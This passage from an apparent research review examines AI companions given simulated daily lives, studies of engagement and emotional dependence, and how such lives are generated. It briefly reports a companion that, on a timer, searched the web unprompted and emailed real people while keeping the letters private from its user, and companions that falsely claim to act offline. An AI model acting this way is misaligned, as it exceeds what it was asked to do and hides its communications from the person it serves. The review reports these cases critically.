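*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,658 people on what is acceptable in economic games when a language model acts on someone's behalf. Participants thought it more acceptable to reject a generous offer from a model than from a person, but just as appropriate for a model to reject someone else's offer as for a person to do so. Gambino and his co-authors would expect roughly this mixture if people have separate rules for machines. Unlike these models, a companion doesn't act on anyone's behalf, so people may judge it by yet another set of rules.

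In *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, Petrasch and Jucks (2026) tested whether people make the same mistake about chatbots that they make about each other. People who know that a remark is sarcastic tend to assume the listener will realise it too, even if the listener lacks the information needed to tell. In the study, 327 German-speaking students watched scenes with ChatGPT's voice function. In one, a student named Hannah asks how long the canteen will be open, follows the chatbot's answer and finds the doors locked. She then thanks the chatbot in a neutral tone for sending her there.

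The chatbot in these scenes had no way of knowing that anything had gone wrong. Even so, participants judged 36% of the time that it took the remark as sarcastic, compared with 1% when its advice had been good (d = 1.14). They were also more likely to expect a reply that fitted the sarcasm, such as an apology (18% compared with 4%, d = 0.41).

Participants' experience with chatbots made no difference, which is evidence against the idea that only newcomers respond this way. That evidence is limited, because about two thirds of the sample had extensive experience and few were newcomers. It is also unclear whether the mistake is a social response, since someone might equally expect a search engine to know what they meant. Petrasch and Jucks think that people wouldn't make the mistake with an ordinary object, but they didn't include an object or a human listener for comparison.

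### Getting used to one particular machine

None of these experiments shows what happens when someone keeps coming back. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) makes the same point about the CASA experiments, whose computers also kept no memory of the user.

In the best-known study of repeated use, published in 2021, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University had over a hundred people, mostly students, talk to the social chatbot Mitsuku every other day for three weeks. Mitsuku had won the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, four times. The researchers told van Zundert (2019), in *Interview on chatbots*, that participants enjoyed the first meeting and found Mitsuku funny, but most were disappointed after a few chats. Heyselaar reports that ratings of intimacy, believability and likeability fell with each conversation, and treats this as a novelty effect, like that of robot tutors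 whose advantage over ordinary teaching shrinks after three weeks.

The participants' complaints suggest a different explanation. They said Mitsuku repeated itself, barely remembered earlier chats, sometimes gave incomprehensible or inappropriate answers, and seemed to lack humour and empathy. A new acquaintance with the same faults would also become less likeable over three weeks. The decline could mean that social responses wear off, or that people kept judging Mitsuku as they would a person and found it poor company. The second explanation is compatible with the Media Equation. Distinguishing between the two explanations would have required a better chatbot for comparison.

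Chatbots built on language models misunderstand users much less, and many companions now have memory. The Mitsuku participants liked it when the chatbot did refer to an earlier conversation, so memory might have slowed the decline. *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* interviewed 25 users of the companion app Replika over 12 weeks and describes relationships that formed gradually, though at very different speeds. But such a study is likely to attract people who have formed a relationship and to miss those who got bored. For a student thesis, Sharma had people use either Replika or Kuki, as Mitsuku is now called, for four weeks. Replika kept them more engaged. Sharma credits this partly to Replika's memory, but the two apps differ in many other ways.

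*Can We Be Friends with GPT?* (2024) notes that group studies in the laboratory and studies of individuals in everyday life contradict each other on whether people form emotional relationships with chatbots. One likely reason is that researchers assign the chatbot in laboratory studies, while everyday users have often chosen theirs. The Mitsuku result is therefore a poor basis for expecting people to tire of a current companion within three weeks, especially one they chose themselves, though it does show that people can be disappointed after a warm first conversation.

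Even when a machine comes to seem more human, people don't necessarily treat it better. In *One size fits all?*, Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 32 people a small robot called Cozmo to keep at home for three days and asked them to spend at least 20 minutes a day with it. Before and after, participants chose one of three everyday items, such as two blue pens and a black one, knowing that Cozmo would choose next. Taking a blue pen is considerate because it leaves Cozmo a choice of colours. By the third day participants saw Cozmo as more human-like, but they were no more considerate towards it than on the first day, when they had shown no consideration.

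One possible reason is that a robot has no use for a pen. In a second experiment, with 200 people and a robot that they only read about, Nientimp and colleagues used items that people rate as about equally valuable to humans and robots, such as USB sticks and cables. This time participants showed some consideration, about as much for the robot as for a human partner. Some earlier studies may therefore have failed to find social responses because they asked people to be considerate about things a machine couldn't use.

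A companion that appears to have a daily life can appear to want many things. A user who knows that the barista opens the shop at six might end the chat early so that the barista can sleep. That would be a social response, and it would reduce engagement. But in the second experiment, the researchers also varied how they described the partner. When they emphasised emotions and intentions, people became more considerate towards the human, while their consideration for the robot did not change. Details such as an early shift may therefore give users opportunities to be considerate without making them more inclined to take them.

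## How a companion is given a daily life

A companion's daily life, such as a barista's early shift, is text that a program generates, usually with a language model, and sends to the companion's model along with the user's message. Some programs simulate the whole day to produce this text. Others ask a language model for a plausible event or pick one from a list. The method affects how much the developer pays and whether there is anything for the user to watch.

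### Simulating a whole day

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the design that He and colleagues later built on. In the paper, a 2023 version of ChatGPT controls 25 characters in a small virtual town called Smallville. A walk appears as a small figure moving across a map, and the model writes both sides of each conversation. Each character starts as a paragraph about a job, habits and relationships, which the program splits into separate memories. It then runs a loop of planning, acting, remembering and reflecting.

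Each morning the program prompts the model with a character's description and a summary of the previous day, and the model generates a plan in five to eight parts. The model then breaks the parts into hours and the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, a student named Klaus would eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because lunch is plausible at each of those times. As the character carries out a step, the program lists the people and objects nearby, and the model either continues with the plan or changes it, for example by starting a conversation.

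Everything that happens goes into a time-stamped list called the memory stream. "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" is a typical entry for a character who works in a coffee shop. The list soon grows too long for a prompt, so the program ranks the entries:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program ranks memories by recency, importance and relevance, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Before scaling, recency falls by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the program last retrieved the memory, from 1 to 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 by the model, which gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Relevance is how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program adds as many of the highest-ranked memories to the prompt as will fit, so a companion built this way would be more likely to mention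 asking out a crush last week than cleaning a room last week.

Two or three times a day, the model also reflects on the 100 latest entries by generating three questions they could answer and drawing general conclusions, such as that Klaus is dedicated to his research. These conclusions also go into the memory stream and influence later plans.

Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rank characters' answers to interview questions by how believable they were. The full design ranked highest, at 29.9 on a scale similar to chess ratings. Removing reflection lowered the rating to 26.9, and removing all access to the memory stream lowered it to 21.2, slightly below the 23.0 for answers that human crowdworkers wrote in character. Participants judged the believability of characters they had watched in a replay, so the result doesn't show whether they were fond of them.

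The characters also embellished what they knew. Isabella had heard that a neighbour called Sam was running for mayor. When asked about it, she added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her.

### From a simulated event to a sentence

He and colleagues connected a similar town to a small device that the user can talk to. Five characters with different jobs move around a map with places to eat, relax and meet. The program keeps two records for the character that talks to the user, one of its simulated life and one of their conversations. Each record holds recent events in detail and summaries of older ones.

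Their sample log entries concern a character called Anty, who meets another called Barr. Put together with their sample reply about the garden, they show how an event reaches the user:

1. The program sends the language model Anty's role and memories and asks for the next destination and activity. Suppose the model picks a walk in the garden.
2. A path-finding algorithm works out a route and moves Anty's figure along it at walking pace. The program logs the arrival.
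3. Barr's figure is also in the garden. Once the two are close enough, the program starts a conversation, and the model writes it turn by turn and determines when it ends. Suppose it is about music.
4. The program stores "Anty had a conversation with Barr", followed by the dialogue, in the record of Anty's life. When enough events have accumulated, the model condenses them into a summary.
5. That evening the user asks Anty about its day. The program sends the question to the model with Anty's role, the conversation so far and both records. The model writes, "Today I met Barr in the garden and we talked about music," and the device speaks the sentence aloud.

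Condensing the log saves space but loses detail. If the user asks a month later which song Barr liked, the summary may not include it. The model could reply that the song isn't in the summary, or it could make up a song, much as Isabella's model made up an announcement.

Users can influence what Anty does. The program puts both records into the prompt when it plans Anty's next move, as well as when Anty talks, so if a user mentions a library, Anty might later go to one. Users can also suggest an activity directly, and if Anty accepts, the program recalculates the plan at once.

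### Making up the day afterwards

A developer saves money by generating only the events in a companion's day that the user will hear about. Simulating 25 characters for two days cost Park and colleagues thousands of dollars and took several days of computing, though language models have become cheaper since.

*HonkaiChat* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used prepared events instead of a simulation. There were 1,300 events, about 50 for each of 26 characters from the Chinese game *Honkai: Star Rail*, such as a character discovering a new way to make coffee. The program added a randomly chosen event to the prompt at the start of a conversation. To test this, the researchers had chatbots talk to each other and had GPT-4 rate the conversations. The abstract reports a significant improvement in engagement, but the results section describes the difference as "not particularly pronounced". The clearest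 benefit was variety, since chatbots without an event often opened by asking whether they could ask a question.

Some open-source companions use a timer instead. In pulse, the program that Feng and colleagues found saving notes about an afternoon without the user, a timer runs the model with a prompt that offers it exploration, creation, contacting the user or rest. Every option, even rest, produces a note that the program includes in later prompts. Another program, dylan-heartbeat, saves diary entries about the times it did not message the user, but Feng and colleagues found no code that returns them to the model, so the diary can't affect what the companion later tells the user. Assistants use the same kind of timer for maintenance, such as merging duplicate notes about the user.

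Timers can also lead to real events, whereas the coffee shop where Musona's barista works is fictional. Feng and colleagues interviewed a woman who had once mentioned to her companion a school she regretted not attending. After a scheduled wake-up, the companion searched the school's website without being asked. She also connected it to email so that it could have pen pals and keep the letters private from her, and it wrote to real people.

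A program can also write a companion's past from before the companion existed. *Deco* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an app that turns a treasured object, such as a plush seal, into a companion. In everyday use, a background process picks suitable activities (the seal explores tidal pools) and writes a diary entry once a day. In a laboratory study, where participants had only just set up their companions, the program wrote entries for the previous two days. Users can also add anecdotes from their years with the object, and the program rewrites these as the companion's own memories. *MemoryForge* (2026) describes generating memories from a character's whole life. One of its prompts specifies that a memory of a habitual activity must start with "I" and include one concrete sensory detail.

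### Whether a user could tell

A user can't tell from a single reply, such as Anty's sentence about Barr, whether the program simulated the event beforehand or made it up on the spot.

Over several weeks, the consistency of a companion's story depends on whether the program saves what it invents. If it makes up a work shift when the user opens the app and then stores it, tomorrow's story can follow from today's as well as it would in a simulation. If it doesn't store the shift, the user may hear on Tuesday that the barista has never met the friend from Monday's story. Such a contradiction is weak evidence that the program invents the companion's life on demand, because simulated characters also get things wrong.

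*The Situated Identity Test* (2026) proposes a stricter check, using pairs of characters with the same public résumé but different life histories. A model given only the résumé can match its answers to the right history only by chance. Testers can run this check because they have both histories, but a companion app user has nothing to compare the barista's answers with.

Users have somewhat better evidence if they can watch the character, which one version of He and colleagues' device allows, or question its friends. If its friend Barr describes the same conversation about music, the two characters probably share a record of it. But a program could have written that record just before the user asked.

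The Media Equation concerns how people respond to what they perceive, so the method used to give a companion a daily life should make little difference to the theory's predictions if users see the same thing. The method matters more when judging whether a company's description of its product is true.

### What companion makers advertise

Wardrake's claim that Musona's companions "were actually doing things" fits a program that runs all day better than one that writes the whole shift when the user returns, but the launch post doesn't specify which Musona is. It describes a profile page where users can check what the companion has been up to, and a fictional city, Musonia, where the companion's friends live. These friends have their own faces and backstories, and some can become the user's companions too. The free version includes the daily life, but users must pay to be introduced to the friends.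 All of this is marketing by the person selling the app, and a post with 19 views and no replies is no evidence that many people want it.

Tolan is an app in which the companion is an animated alien. In *Introducing Tolan*, Farmer (2025), the company's founder, claims that over 500,000 people had made one by February 2025. Farmer writes that each Tolan has its "own unique life" and loves to talk about it. The company says it tunes this sharing to "model healthy attachment", using a framework that Farmer calls SPT. This is probably social penetration theory, the idea that people grow closer by gradually revealing more about themselves. Farmer offers no measurements of attachment. Farmer also contrasts Tolan with companions that "try to pull you into their world", and claims that a Tolan is more curious about the user's.

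In November 2026, Tolan's homepage advertised a "friendly guide" that feels natural "without pretending to be human", and did not mention the companion having a life of its own. The company may have changed the product or only its marketing.

### Rules against an offline life

Other developers want the opposite. In *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of how well AI agents remember their work with a particular user, made up of about 51,000 synthetic sessions. The prompt for generating the dialogues includes a rule that the agent "must not invent an offline life for itself in the days between," but the simulated user is supposed to come back with news, such as the arrival of some shoes. The rule is meant to make the test material realistic, and Tao and colleagues did not test whether companions obey such a rule or whether users are better off when they do.

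*CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companions, fails a companion that falsely claims it can operate offline, persist, or act on its own outside the conversation. In one scenario, a user whose phone will be off asks the companion to go to an aid office in the morning and claim a grant. If the companion falsely says yes, a user who believes it could lose the money. A companion's story about its shift as a barista is much less risky, but insisting that it really was at work would seem to break the same rule. Whether a claim is false also depends on how the companion is built, because one with a timer does run while the user is away.

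### The cues that a daily life combines

A displayed daily life combines at least six social cues. A developer could use any of them without the rest:

| Cue | What the user notices | Example without a displayed daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | The companion is the same individual as yesterday | The agent in the benchmark by Tao and colleagues, which remembers earlier sessions |
| Autonomy | It does things that nobody asked for | An assistant that looks up a topic the user once mentioned |
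| Self-disclosure | It reveals things about itself | Moon's computer, which told people that it crashed |
| Ties to others | It has friends, relatives or colleagues | A fixed backstory that mentions a sister |
| Unavailability | It is busy or asleep | An app that closes at night |
| Unprompted messages | It writes first | A reminder about an unfinished task |

Existing systems combine these cues differently. The chef companion from He and colleagues has an occupation, acquaintances and things to tell, but rarely starts a conversation. The companion that Jiang and colleagues built sleeps, and it also messages the user first, but only when its mood is positive or neutral and only as often as the user allows. Miru, an open-source companion that Feng and colleagues also examined, can send a greeting after a long silence, and its prompt describes a long absence as a possible sign of coldness.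 Like an assistant's reminder, the greeting comes without the user writing first, but Miru sends it because of the relationship rather than a task.

A companion may be unavailable only in its story. Musona advertises unlimited chat, so the barista can presumably reply in the middle of a shift, when a human barista would be serving customers. The user then hears about a busy life without having to wait for a reply. An app that made the user wait until the shift ended would be a test of actual unavailability instead.

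Even a randomised comparison between a companion with a full daily life and one without can't show which cue made the difference. In the study by He et al., every version remembered conversations with the user, which kept one cue partly constant, but the simulated life still added autonomy, ties to others and more self-disclosure together. Testing every combination of the six cues would take 64 versions of the companion (2⁶), while testing a single cue takes only two. For example, a companion presented as a barista could tell both groups the same stories but send the first message in only one group.

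## Experiments in which an agent had a life of its own

Bickmore, Schulman and Yin of Northeastern University tested whether it matters that a companion has a life of its own. They had two versions of an agent tell the same stories and changed only whose life the stories described. They reported the trial in 2009 and 2010, long before language models could invent a companion's daily life. In *What Kind of Stories Should a Virtual Human Swap?* (2016), Gilani, Sheetz and colleagues tested a similar contrast in single conversations.

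### The same stories about oneself or a friend

The Northeastern agent was an animated exercise counsellor that people talked to once a day on their home computers. Some users of an earlier version had wished the counsellor had more of a human life. The researchers wanted to give it one but worried that users would feel deceived, since a computer character can't have grown up anywhere.

Twenty-six people aged 54 to 67, 21 of them women, talked with an agent that acted as an exercise counsellor. Half were randomly assigned to a version that introduced its stories with "I'd like to tell you some stories about myself." The other half used a version that told the same stories about a friend who was also an exercise counsellor, with little more than the pronouns changed. People took part for 5 to 37 days (mean 28.8) and received a dollar for each day they finished a conversation. After each conversation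 they rated, from 1 to 5, how much they enjoyed the stories, how much they looked forward to talking to the counsellor, and how dishonest it seemed.

People who heard the stories as events from the counsellor's own life were more likely to talk to it on any given day, and they enjoyed the stories more. They didn't look forward to the conversations significantly more or find the counsellor more dishonest. They also walked fewer steps, although the programme was meant to encourage exercise.

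So a first-person life increased engagement, which is part of the third link in the inference. Looking forward to a conversation is closer to wanting it than engagement is, but the trial found no difference between the groups on that question. People in both groups already rated it an average of 4.22 out of 5, which left little room for a difference.

The dishonesty ratings were already low after the first conversation, averaging 1.69. This fits the Media Equation, since people who respond to a character by habit don't consider whether its stories could be true. It fits equally well with people treating the stories as fiction, since readers don't generally think a novel's narrator is lying to them.

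The walking result looks a little like dependence, because people used the counsellor more but benefited less from it. The researchers suggest that daily check-ins may work less well the more often people have them, or that people took a more lifelike counsellor less seriously. Neither explanation involves people finding the counsellor hard to give up, and these participants could not have known that they might have walked further with the other version.

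With both versions, enjoyment of the stories also fell by about 0.035 points a day, or roughly one point over a month, and people talked to the counsellor less often over time. The researchers attribute this to repetition, because the program assembled each day's story from a small stock of fragments. A language model doesn't have that limit, so the decline might be slower with a current companion.

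The main limitation for the question of daily lives is that every participant heard continuing stories about somebody. The counsellor without a life story passed on news about a friend instead. The trial therefore compares stories about the counsellor's own life with stories about someone else's, and can't show whether hearing such stories made a difference. A counsellor that told no stories might have done better or worse than both versions.

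A second trial by the same group suggests that variety could explain part of the appeal of a daily life. For several months, 24 older adults talked to a counsellor that either used the same words and order of topics every day or varied them and the background picture. Each person who stayed in the trial then switched to the other version. People talked to the varied counsellor more often and were more likely to report a strong desire to continue, but they walked about 850 fewer steps a day with it. The life-story trial also found more use and less walking, but here the counsellor had no life story. A companion with a new story after every barista shift also offers variety, so a trial that compared it with a companion that had no news would have to give the second one something else new to talk about.

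### Swapping stories with a stranger

Gilani and colleagues recruited 60 people through Craigslist and had each person talk to two characters, Arnold and Arron. Participants asked each character ten ice-breaker questions, such as whether it played sports, and the character answered each one and then asked it back. Arnold told stories about himself, while Arron told stories about somebody he knew.

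A third of the participants saw videos of real people playing Arnold and Arron. Another third saw animated characters telling the same human stories, and the rest saw animated characters who talked about being computer-generated. In the human version, Arnold queued for an autograph from the American football player Hines Ward, whereas in the computer version he had met Ward but couldn't get an autograph, and had kept the conversation logs.

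On a rapport scale from 1 to 5, Arnold averaged 3.61 and Arron 3.42, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .08). A second set of rapport questions showed a clearer difference (3.41 against 3.10). Participants also reported sharing more personal information with Arnold (3.92 against 3.65) and rated him more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.55).

The evidence from people's behavior was weaker than the evidence from their reports. They talked longer to whichever character came second, but no longer to Arnold than to Arron. Trustworthiness was one of 30 personality traits that Gilani and colleagues tested, and one or two of 30 tests will usually come out significant by chance. Arnold always told the first-person stories, so some people may just have preferred his face or manner.

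Moon's computer disclosed facts about being a computer, so that experiment did not show whether a fictional human life would work better. Gilani and colleagues partly answer this question. Arnold had an advantage on the main rapport scale only when the characters told human stories, not when they talked about being computer-generated. But the kind of life made no clear difference on the second rapport scale or in the reports of self-disclosure. Gilani and colleagues also cite a study of a robot exercise coach for adolescents, which claimed to be either a traveller from another planet or a robot. The two versions got similar ratings and the adolescents were equally active with both, so an invented life had no visible advantage over a true one.

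### Hearing about a life and watching one

Unlike the Northeastern trial, the user study by He and colleagues included a version with no simulated life. They gave 24 people aged 18 to 30 a small round touchscreen for talking to the restaurant chef. Eight people got a chef that remembered only its conversations with them. Another eight got a chef that could also mention events from its simulated life, and the last eight could watch that life on the screen as well. Everyone had two sessions of about 15 minutes on separate days.

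After each session, participants filled in a questionnaire with a seven-point scale. One question, which He and colleagues had added to an existing set, measured how equal the relationship felt. In interviews, participants described what the chef was to them. The researchers then told participants who hadn't seen the simulated life about it, and recorded whether their descriptions changed.

| Version | Average equality rating (standard deviation) | Called the chef a friend, partner or similar | After hearing about the simulated life |
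|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated life | 5.06 (1.99) | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Life mentioned in conversation | 5.75 (1.28) | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Life also visible on screen | 6.56 (0.62) | 6 of 8 | Not applicable |

The averages rise in the order expected if a displayed life made the relationship feel more equal. He and colleagues checked this with a permutation test, which shuffles people between the groups at random and counts how often differences at least as large appear. This happened in 12% of shuffles (p = .120), well above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The difference was 1.50 points between the visible life and no life (p = .077), and 0.81 points between the visible life and the one users only heard about (p = .166).

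A study this small could easily miss a real effect. How large an effect would it have detected reliably? The usual standard is an 80% chance of getting a significant result. For two groups of eight, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Ratings in the groups with no life and with a visible life had a combined standard deviation of about 1.47 points.
2. The standard error, meaning the typical error in the difference between the two averages, is 1.47 × √(1/8 + 1/8), or about 0.74 points.
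3. With 16 people, a difference has to exceed about 2.14 standard errors to be significant. To have an 80% chance of exceeding that, the true difference has to be about 0.87 standard errors larger still, or roughly 3 in all.
4. Three standard errors are about 2.2 points, or 1.5 standard deviations (d = 1.5).

That is nearly twice the threshold for a large effect, and the scale could not have shown a difference that big, because people whose agent had no simulated life already averaged 5.06 out of 7, only 1.94 points below the maximum. The study would have needed about 17 people per group to reliably detect a true difference as large as the 1.50 points it observed, and 64 per group to detect a medium effect.

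For a text companion such as Musona's barista, the most relevant comparison is between an agent with no life of its own and one whose life users only hear about. The difference was 0.69 points, about 0.4 standard deviations. If this is the true effect, a trial would need more than 90 people per group to detect it reliably.

The labels are no stronger evidence than the ratings. If the display had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 2 of 8 against 6 of 8 would still occur about 13% of the time. However, two people in the first group changed their description after only hearing that the chef had a world of its own. Either a sentence of explanation has some of the effect of a simulation, or they guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

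Some participants dismissed the agent's life altogether. One thought the chef's life and world were "just a written setting." According to He and colleagues, people who knew more about AI often reacted this way. Another participant, who had only heard about the chef's desserts, couldn't believe in a chef whose food they couldn't eat, but expected that watching the chef cook would help. A participant who could see the character's world as they explored it said that when you see the character move, "your subconscious just assumes it's actually a person."

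That last remark sounds like the Media Equation, but the study was not a good test of it. The theory concerns mindless responses, and people are likely to reflect when asked how equal a relationship feels or what they would call the chef. Someone who dismisses the chef's life as scripted might still be polite to the chef, but He and colleagues didn't measure politeness.

Feeling equal to someone is also very different from depending on them. One participant felt equal to the chef as its customer, but customers rarely become dependent on a chef after two visits. The remark closest to attachment was that the chef felt like "having a friend at home who is always waiting for me." Constant availability is an odd thing to value in a character whose main appeal is supposed to be that it has other things to do. He et al. warn against designs that deliberately increase emotional dependence, but their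 questionnaire did not measure it.

### A receptionist with a love life

Two short sessions can't show what happens when an agent's life unfolds over a year. Carnegie Mellon University had already tried giving a robot such a life. In November 2003, its Robotics Institute installed Valerie, a robot receptionist with a cartoonish face on a screen, in a booth near the main entrance. Visitors typed questions and Valerie answered aloud.

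*Believable Robot Characters* (Simmons, Makatchev and colleagues, 2011) describes how Valerie's life was created. Staff and students from the university's drama school made her a woman in her mid-twenties who had trouble with her mother and her boyfriends and longed to become a lounge singer. For each academic year they wrote three or four storylines, each building to a climax, and scheduled every event for a particular day. If a romantic date was scheduled for Saturday, the robot could start talking nervously about it three days before and report afterwards that it had gone badly. The program looked up which lines were valid on the day someone asked.

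According to *Designing Robots for Long-Term Social Interaction* (2005), many visitors still interacted with Valerie every day over nine months, although few of the conversations lasted long. Brief daily contact is a kind of engagement that people also have with a colleague at the front desk.

Conversations with a later robot receptionist, Tank, whose backstory included jobs at NASA and the CIA, give some idea of how much visitors cared about its life. Simmons and colleagues classified 197 interactions from five days in March 2008. People talked about the robot itself in 31% of them and asked for directions, the weather or the time in about 43%. Only 6.6% combined a request for information with talk about the robot, which suggests that the visitors who wanted help and those who were curious about Tank were mostly different people. If companion users divide in the same way, a daily life will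 matter a great deal to some and hardly at all to others.

Simmons and colleagues also report that many people came back to follow the stories and that some became "quite emotionally attached." This is the most relevant observation in the article, but they describe it as anecdotal and give no numbers. They also didn't test the robot without a story, so even a careful count of attached visitors couldn't have shown that the story caused the attachment. Dependence is also less likely to develop in a public corridor than in a private chat, because a corridor is a poor place to seek comfort.

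One experiment varied the robot's mood to match its storyline. For nine weeks, Valerie's face and gestures were happy, sad or neutral on different days. In busy weeks, visitors typed more to a happy or sad robot than to a neutral one (3.92 and 3.79 turns, compared with 3.33). In quiet weeks, they typed less to a happy or sad robot (3.49 and 3.74, compared with 4.19). Simmons and colleagues suggest that busy weeks bring more newcomers, who find a robot with moods interesting, while regulars understand the mood and need fewer words. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers inferred who was a regular from how busy the corridor was. If it is right, conversation length is a misleading measure of a regular user's relationship with the robot.

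### Doing things and feeling things

A companion that spends the day at a coffee shop appears to act on its own, and if it comes home tired, it also appears to feel. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 2,702 people that separated impressions of autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, from impressions of sentience, the capacity to sense and feel.

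Participants read about Corion, an imaginary artificial assistant. In the first experiment, half of the 254 participants read that Corion could turn itself on and set its own goals. For example, when a breeze cooled the room, Corion switched itself on, abandoned its calculations and began reading about wind and heat. The other half read that Corion stayed off until someone turned it on. In the second experiment, with 256 participants, Corion either enjoyed the breeze intensely or felt nothing. Everyone in these two experiments also read about the same bad day at work, when Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it stay late. The last two experiments combined the descriptions of Corion's independence and feelings.

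Describing Corion as autonomous made people think it had much more of a mind (d = 1.47), and describing it as sentient had an even larger effect (d = 2.14). Describing it as autonomous also made it seem more sentient, by about 30 points on a 100-point scale (d = 1.30), though that description was about independence and not feelings. A companion that appears to do things on its own may therefore seem to users to have feelings, even if its stories never mention any.

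The effects on how people thought AI deserved to be treated were much smaller. In the first experiment, autonomy increased support for treating AIs well by 0.44 standard deviations. It also made AI seem more harmful (d = 0.28). Across all four experiments, sentience increased moral consideration more than autonomy did, while autonomy increased the sense of threat more. A companion's independence might therefore put some users off, although these questions were about AI in general, and a companion presented as a barista who goes to the cinema is less alarming.

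Pauketat and colleagues show that a few sentences about what an agent does on its own can change what people believe about it. Those beliefs are anthropomorphism, so they aren't evidence for the Media Equation. Nobody in these experiments talked to Corion or could have become attached to it, and the questionnaires didn't cover attachment or dependence.

He and colleagues point out that their simulated chef displays autonomy but is not presented as capable of feeling. If users depend on a companion partly because they think it would be hurt if they left, a companion presented as having feelings might increase dependence more than one that only has a schedule. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of companion among people who were using them.

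### Diaries and unprompted messages

Newer studies use agents that look more like commercial companions. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people try two versions of their app in one session. One version had the diary-writing companion based on a treasured object, usually a plush toy, and the other had a companion whose picture, backstory and personality people chose themselves. On seven-point scales, people rated their emotional bond with the object-based companion at 5.80 and with the other at 3.36. Nineteen of the 25 chose the object-based companion as the one with more of a life of its own.

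These are big differences, but the treasured object could account for most of them. Jiang and colleagues admitted only people who had been attached to their object for at least six months, so the bond predated the app. Six people even thought the other companion had more of a life of its own than the toy's companion did. One explained that the toy's companion "lives because I lived," since its history came from its owner.

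People asked the object-based companion about its state and activities in 24.9% of their messages, compared with 12.4% for the other companion, but they told it less about their own lives (13.7% compared with 24.8%). This is surprising because Moon's result suggested that a companion's disclosures would lead users to open up. In a first conversation, users may instead talk about the companion's interesting life and have less time to talk about their own.

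This changed over the following week, when 17 of the participants used the object-based companion at home. As the days went by, they told it more about their lives and asked fewer questions about who it was. They opened the diary more often than they wrote to the companion, averaging 41.1 diary views and 23.6 messages each. One participant said the diary created a "mystery" that brought her back. That kind of curiosity needs little social exchange, as with a television serial.

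How much people used the app didn't significantly predict how strong a bond they reported. But with 17 people, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate one could have gone undetected. Average well-being rose slightly, from 2.65 to 3.01 (p = .040), but there was no comparison group without the app. Loneliness didn't change significantly.

Some participants had less happy reactions. One felt guilty on seeing her toy alone on the bed, and felt worse after reading a complaint in the companion's diary that she hadn't come to find it. When another mentioned feeling dizzy, the companion's mood dropped too, and she ended up looking after it and holding back her own bad feelings. In the home study, about 5% of messages comforted the companion. Looking after a companion can be a sign of attachment, or just good manners towards something that seems upset. Several people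 also asked for more time before deleting the app, which Jiang and colleagues allowed while they exported the chats and diaries.

People responded much less warmly to a companion in a Tokyo workplace. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) gave nine colleagues a companion called Lita for about a month on Slack, an office messaging service. Lita had a childlike character and no job, but it kept a first-person record of how it was supposedly changing. Every three minutes, a program generated a thought that Lita could share unprompted. A second step, instructed to stay silent when in doubt, decided whether to send it.

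When Lita's colleagues were asked whether they would miss talking to it, their average answer was about a quarter of the way up the scale. Six of the nine described it as someone they didn't really know yet. Asked for a single word, one offered "passer-by" and another "drifting ghost." Only one person agreed that Lita felt itself changing and growing through its conversations. So an agent can write to people first for a month, and have a story to tell about itself, without most people caring much whether it stays.

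There are many possible reasons. Lita's users were IT consultants who hadn't gone looking for a companion, and two of its three memory systems never built up knowledge the way Ikeda and Ishikawa intended. There was also no version of Lita that only replied to messages, so nobody knows whether the unprompted ones helped or hurt.

Interviews with people who chose their own companion gave different results. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified theirs, nine of whom described the companion as a romantic partner. The women still felt that the companion made its own choices, even when it woke on a timer they had set. In another interview study, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), some participants felt understood because the companion's made-up experiences resembled theirs, so a companion with a busy life as a barista might do little for a user who is lonely and out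 of work. But Feng and colleagues looked for people with a sustained relationship, so we can't tell from their interviews how many users try such a companion and lose interest.

### Whether any study measured dependence

No study described here measured emotional dependence. The outcomes that came closest were these:

| Agent | What the researchers varied | People | Contact | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
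| Exercise counsellor | Whose life the stories described | 26 | 28.8 days on average | Looking forward to conversations |
| Arnold and Arron | Whose life it was, and whether it was human | 60 | Two conversations | Rapport |
| Restaurant chef | Whether there was a simulated life, and whether users could watch it | 24 | Two sessions of about 15 minutes | Feeling of equality; friend and partner labels |
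| Valerie | Mood, for nine weeks | Passers-by | Brief visits, some of them daily | Anecdotes of attachment |
| Corion | Descriptions of autonomy and sentience | 2,702 | Reading a text | Moral consideration |
| Companion from a treasured object | Object-based or customised companion | 25, then 17 | One session, then seven days | Emotional bond |
| Lita | Nothing | 9 | About a month | Expecting to miss the conversations |

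Only Lita's users were asked about separation, and they answered while they could still imagine the loss as minor. None of the researchers took an agent away for a week to see who became distressed, or asked whether people had tried to use it less and failed. The exercise trial recorded daily use for long enough to detect a habit forming, but researchers can't tell a habit from dependence by use alone, particularly when participants earn a dollar for each conversation.

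A trial that measured dependence would also have to be much larger. If 3% of users became dependent on a companion without a daily life and 6% on an otherwise identical companion with one, a trial would need about 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that used a questionnaire to give everyone a dependence score would need fewer, about 64 per group for a medium difference and 400 for a small one. The largest of these experiments in which people talked to an agent had 60 participants and lasted two conversations.

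## What emotional dependence on a companion is and how it is measured

Researchers who want to give every user in a trial a dependence score need questions that distinguish dependence from fondness or heavy use of the app. Psychologists already had such questions about couples. They define emotional dependence as an excessive attachment to a partner that a person maintains despite seeing the relationship as bad for them. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, applied this idea to the companion app Replika, which had over 10 million users that year.

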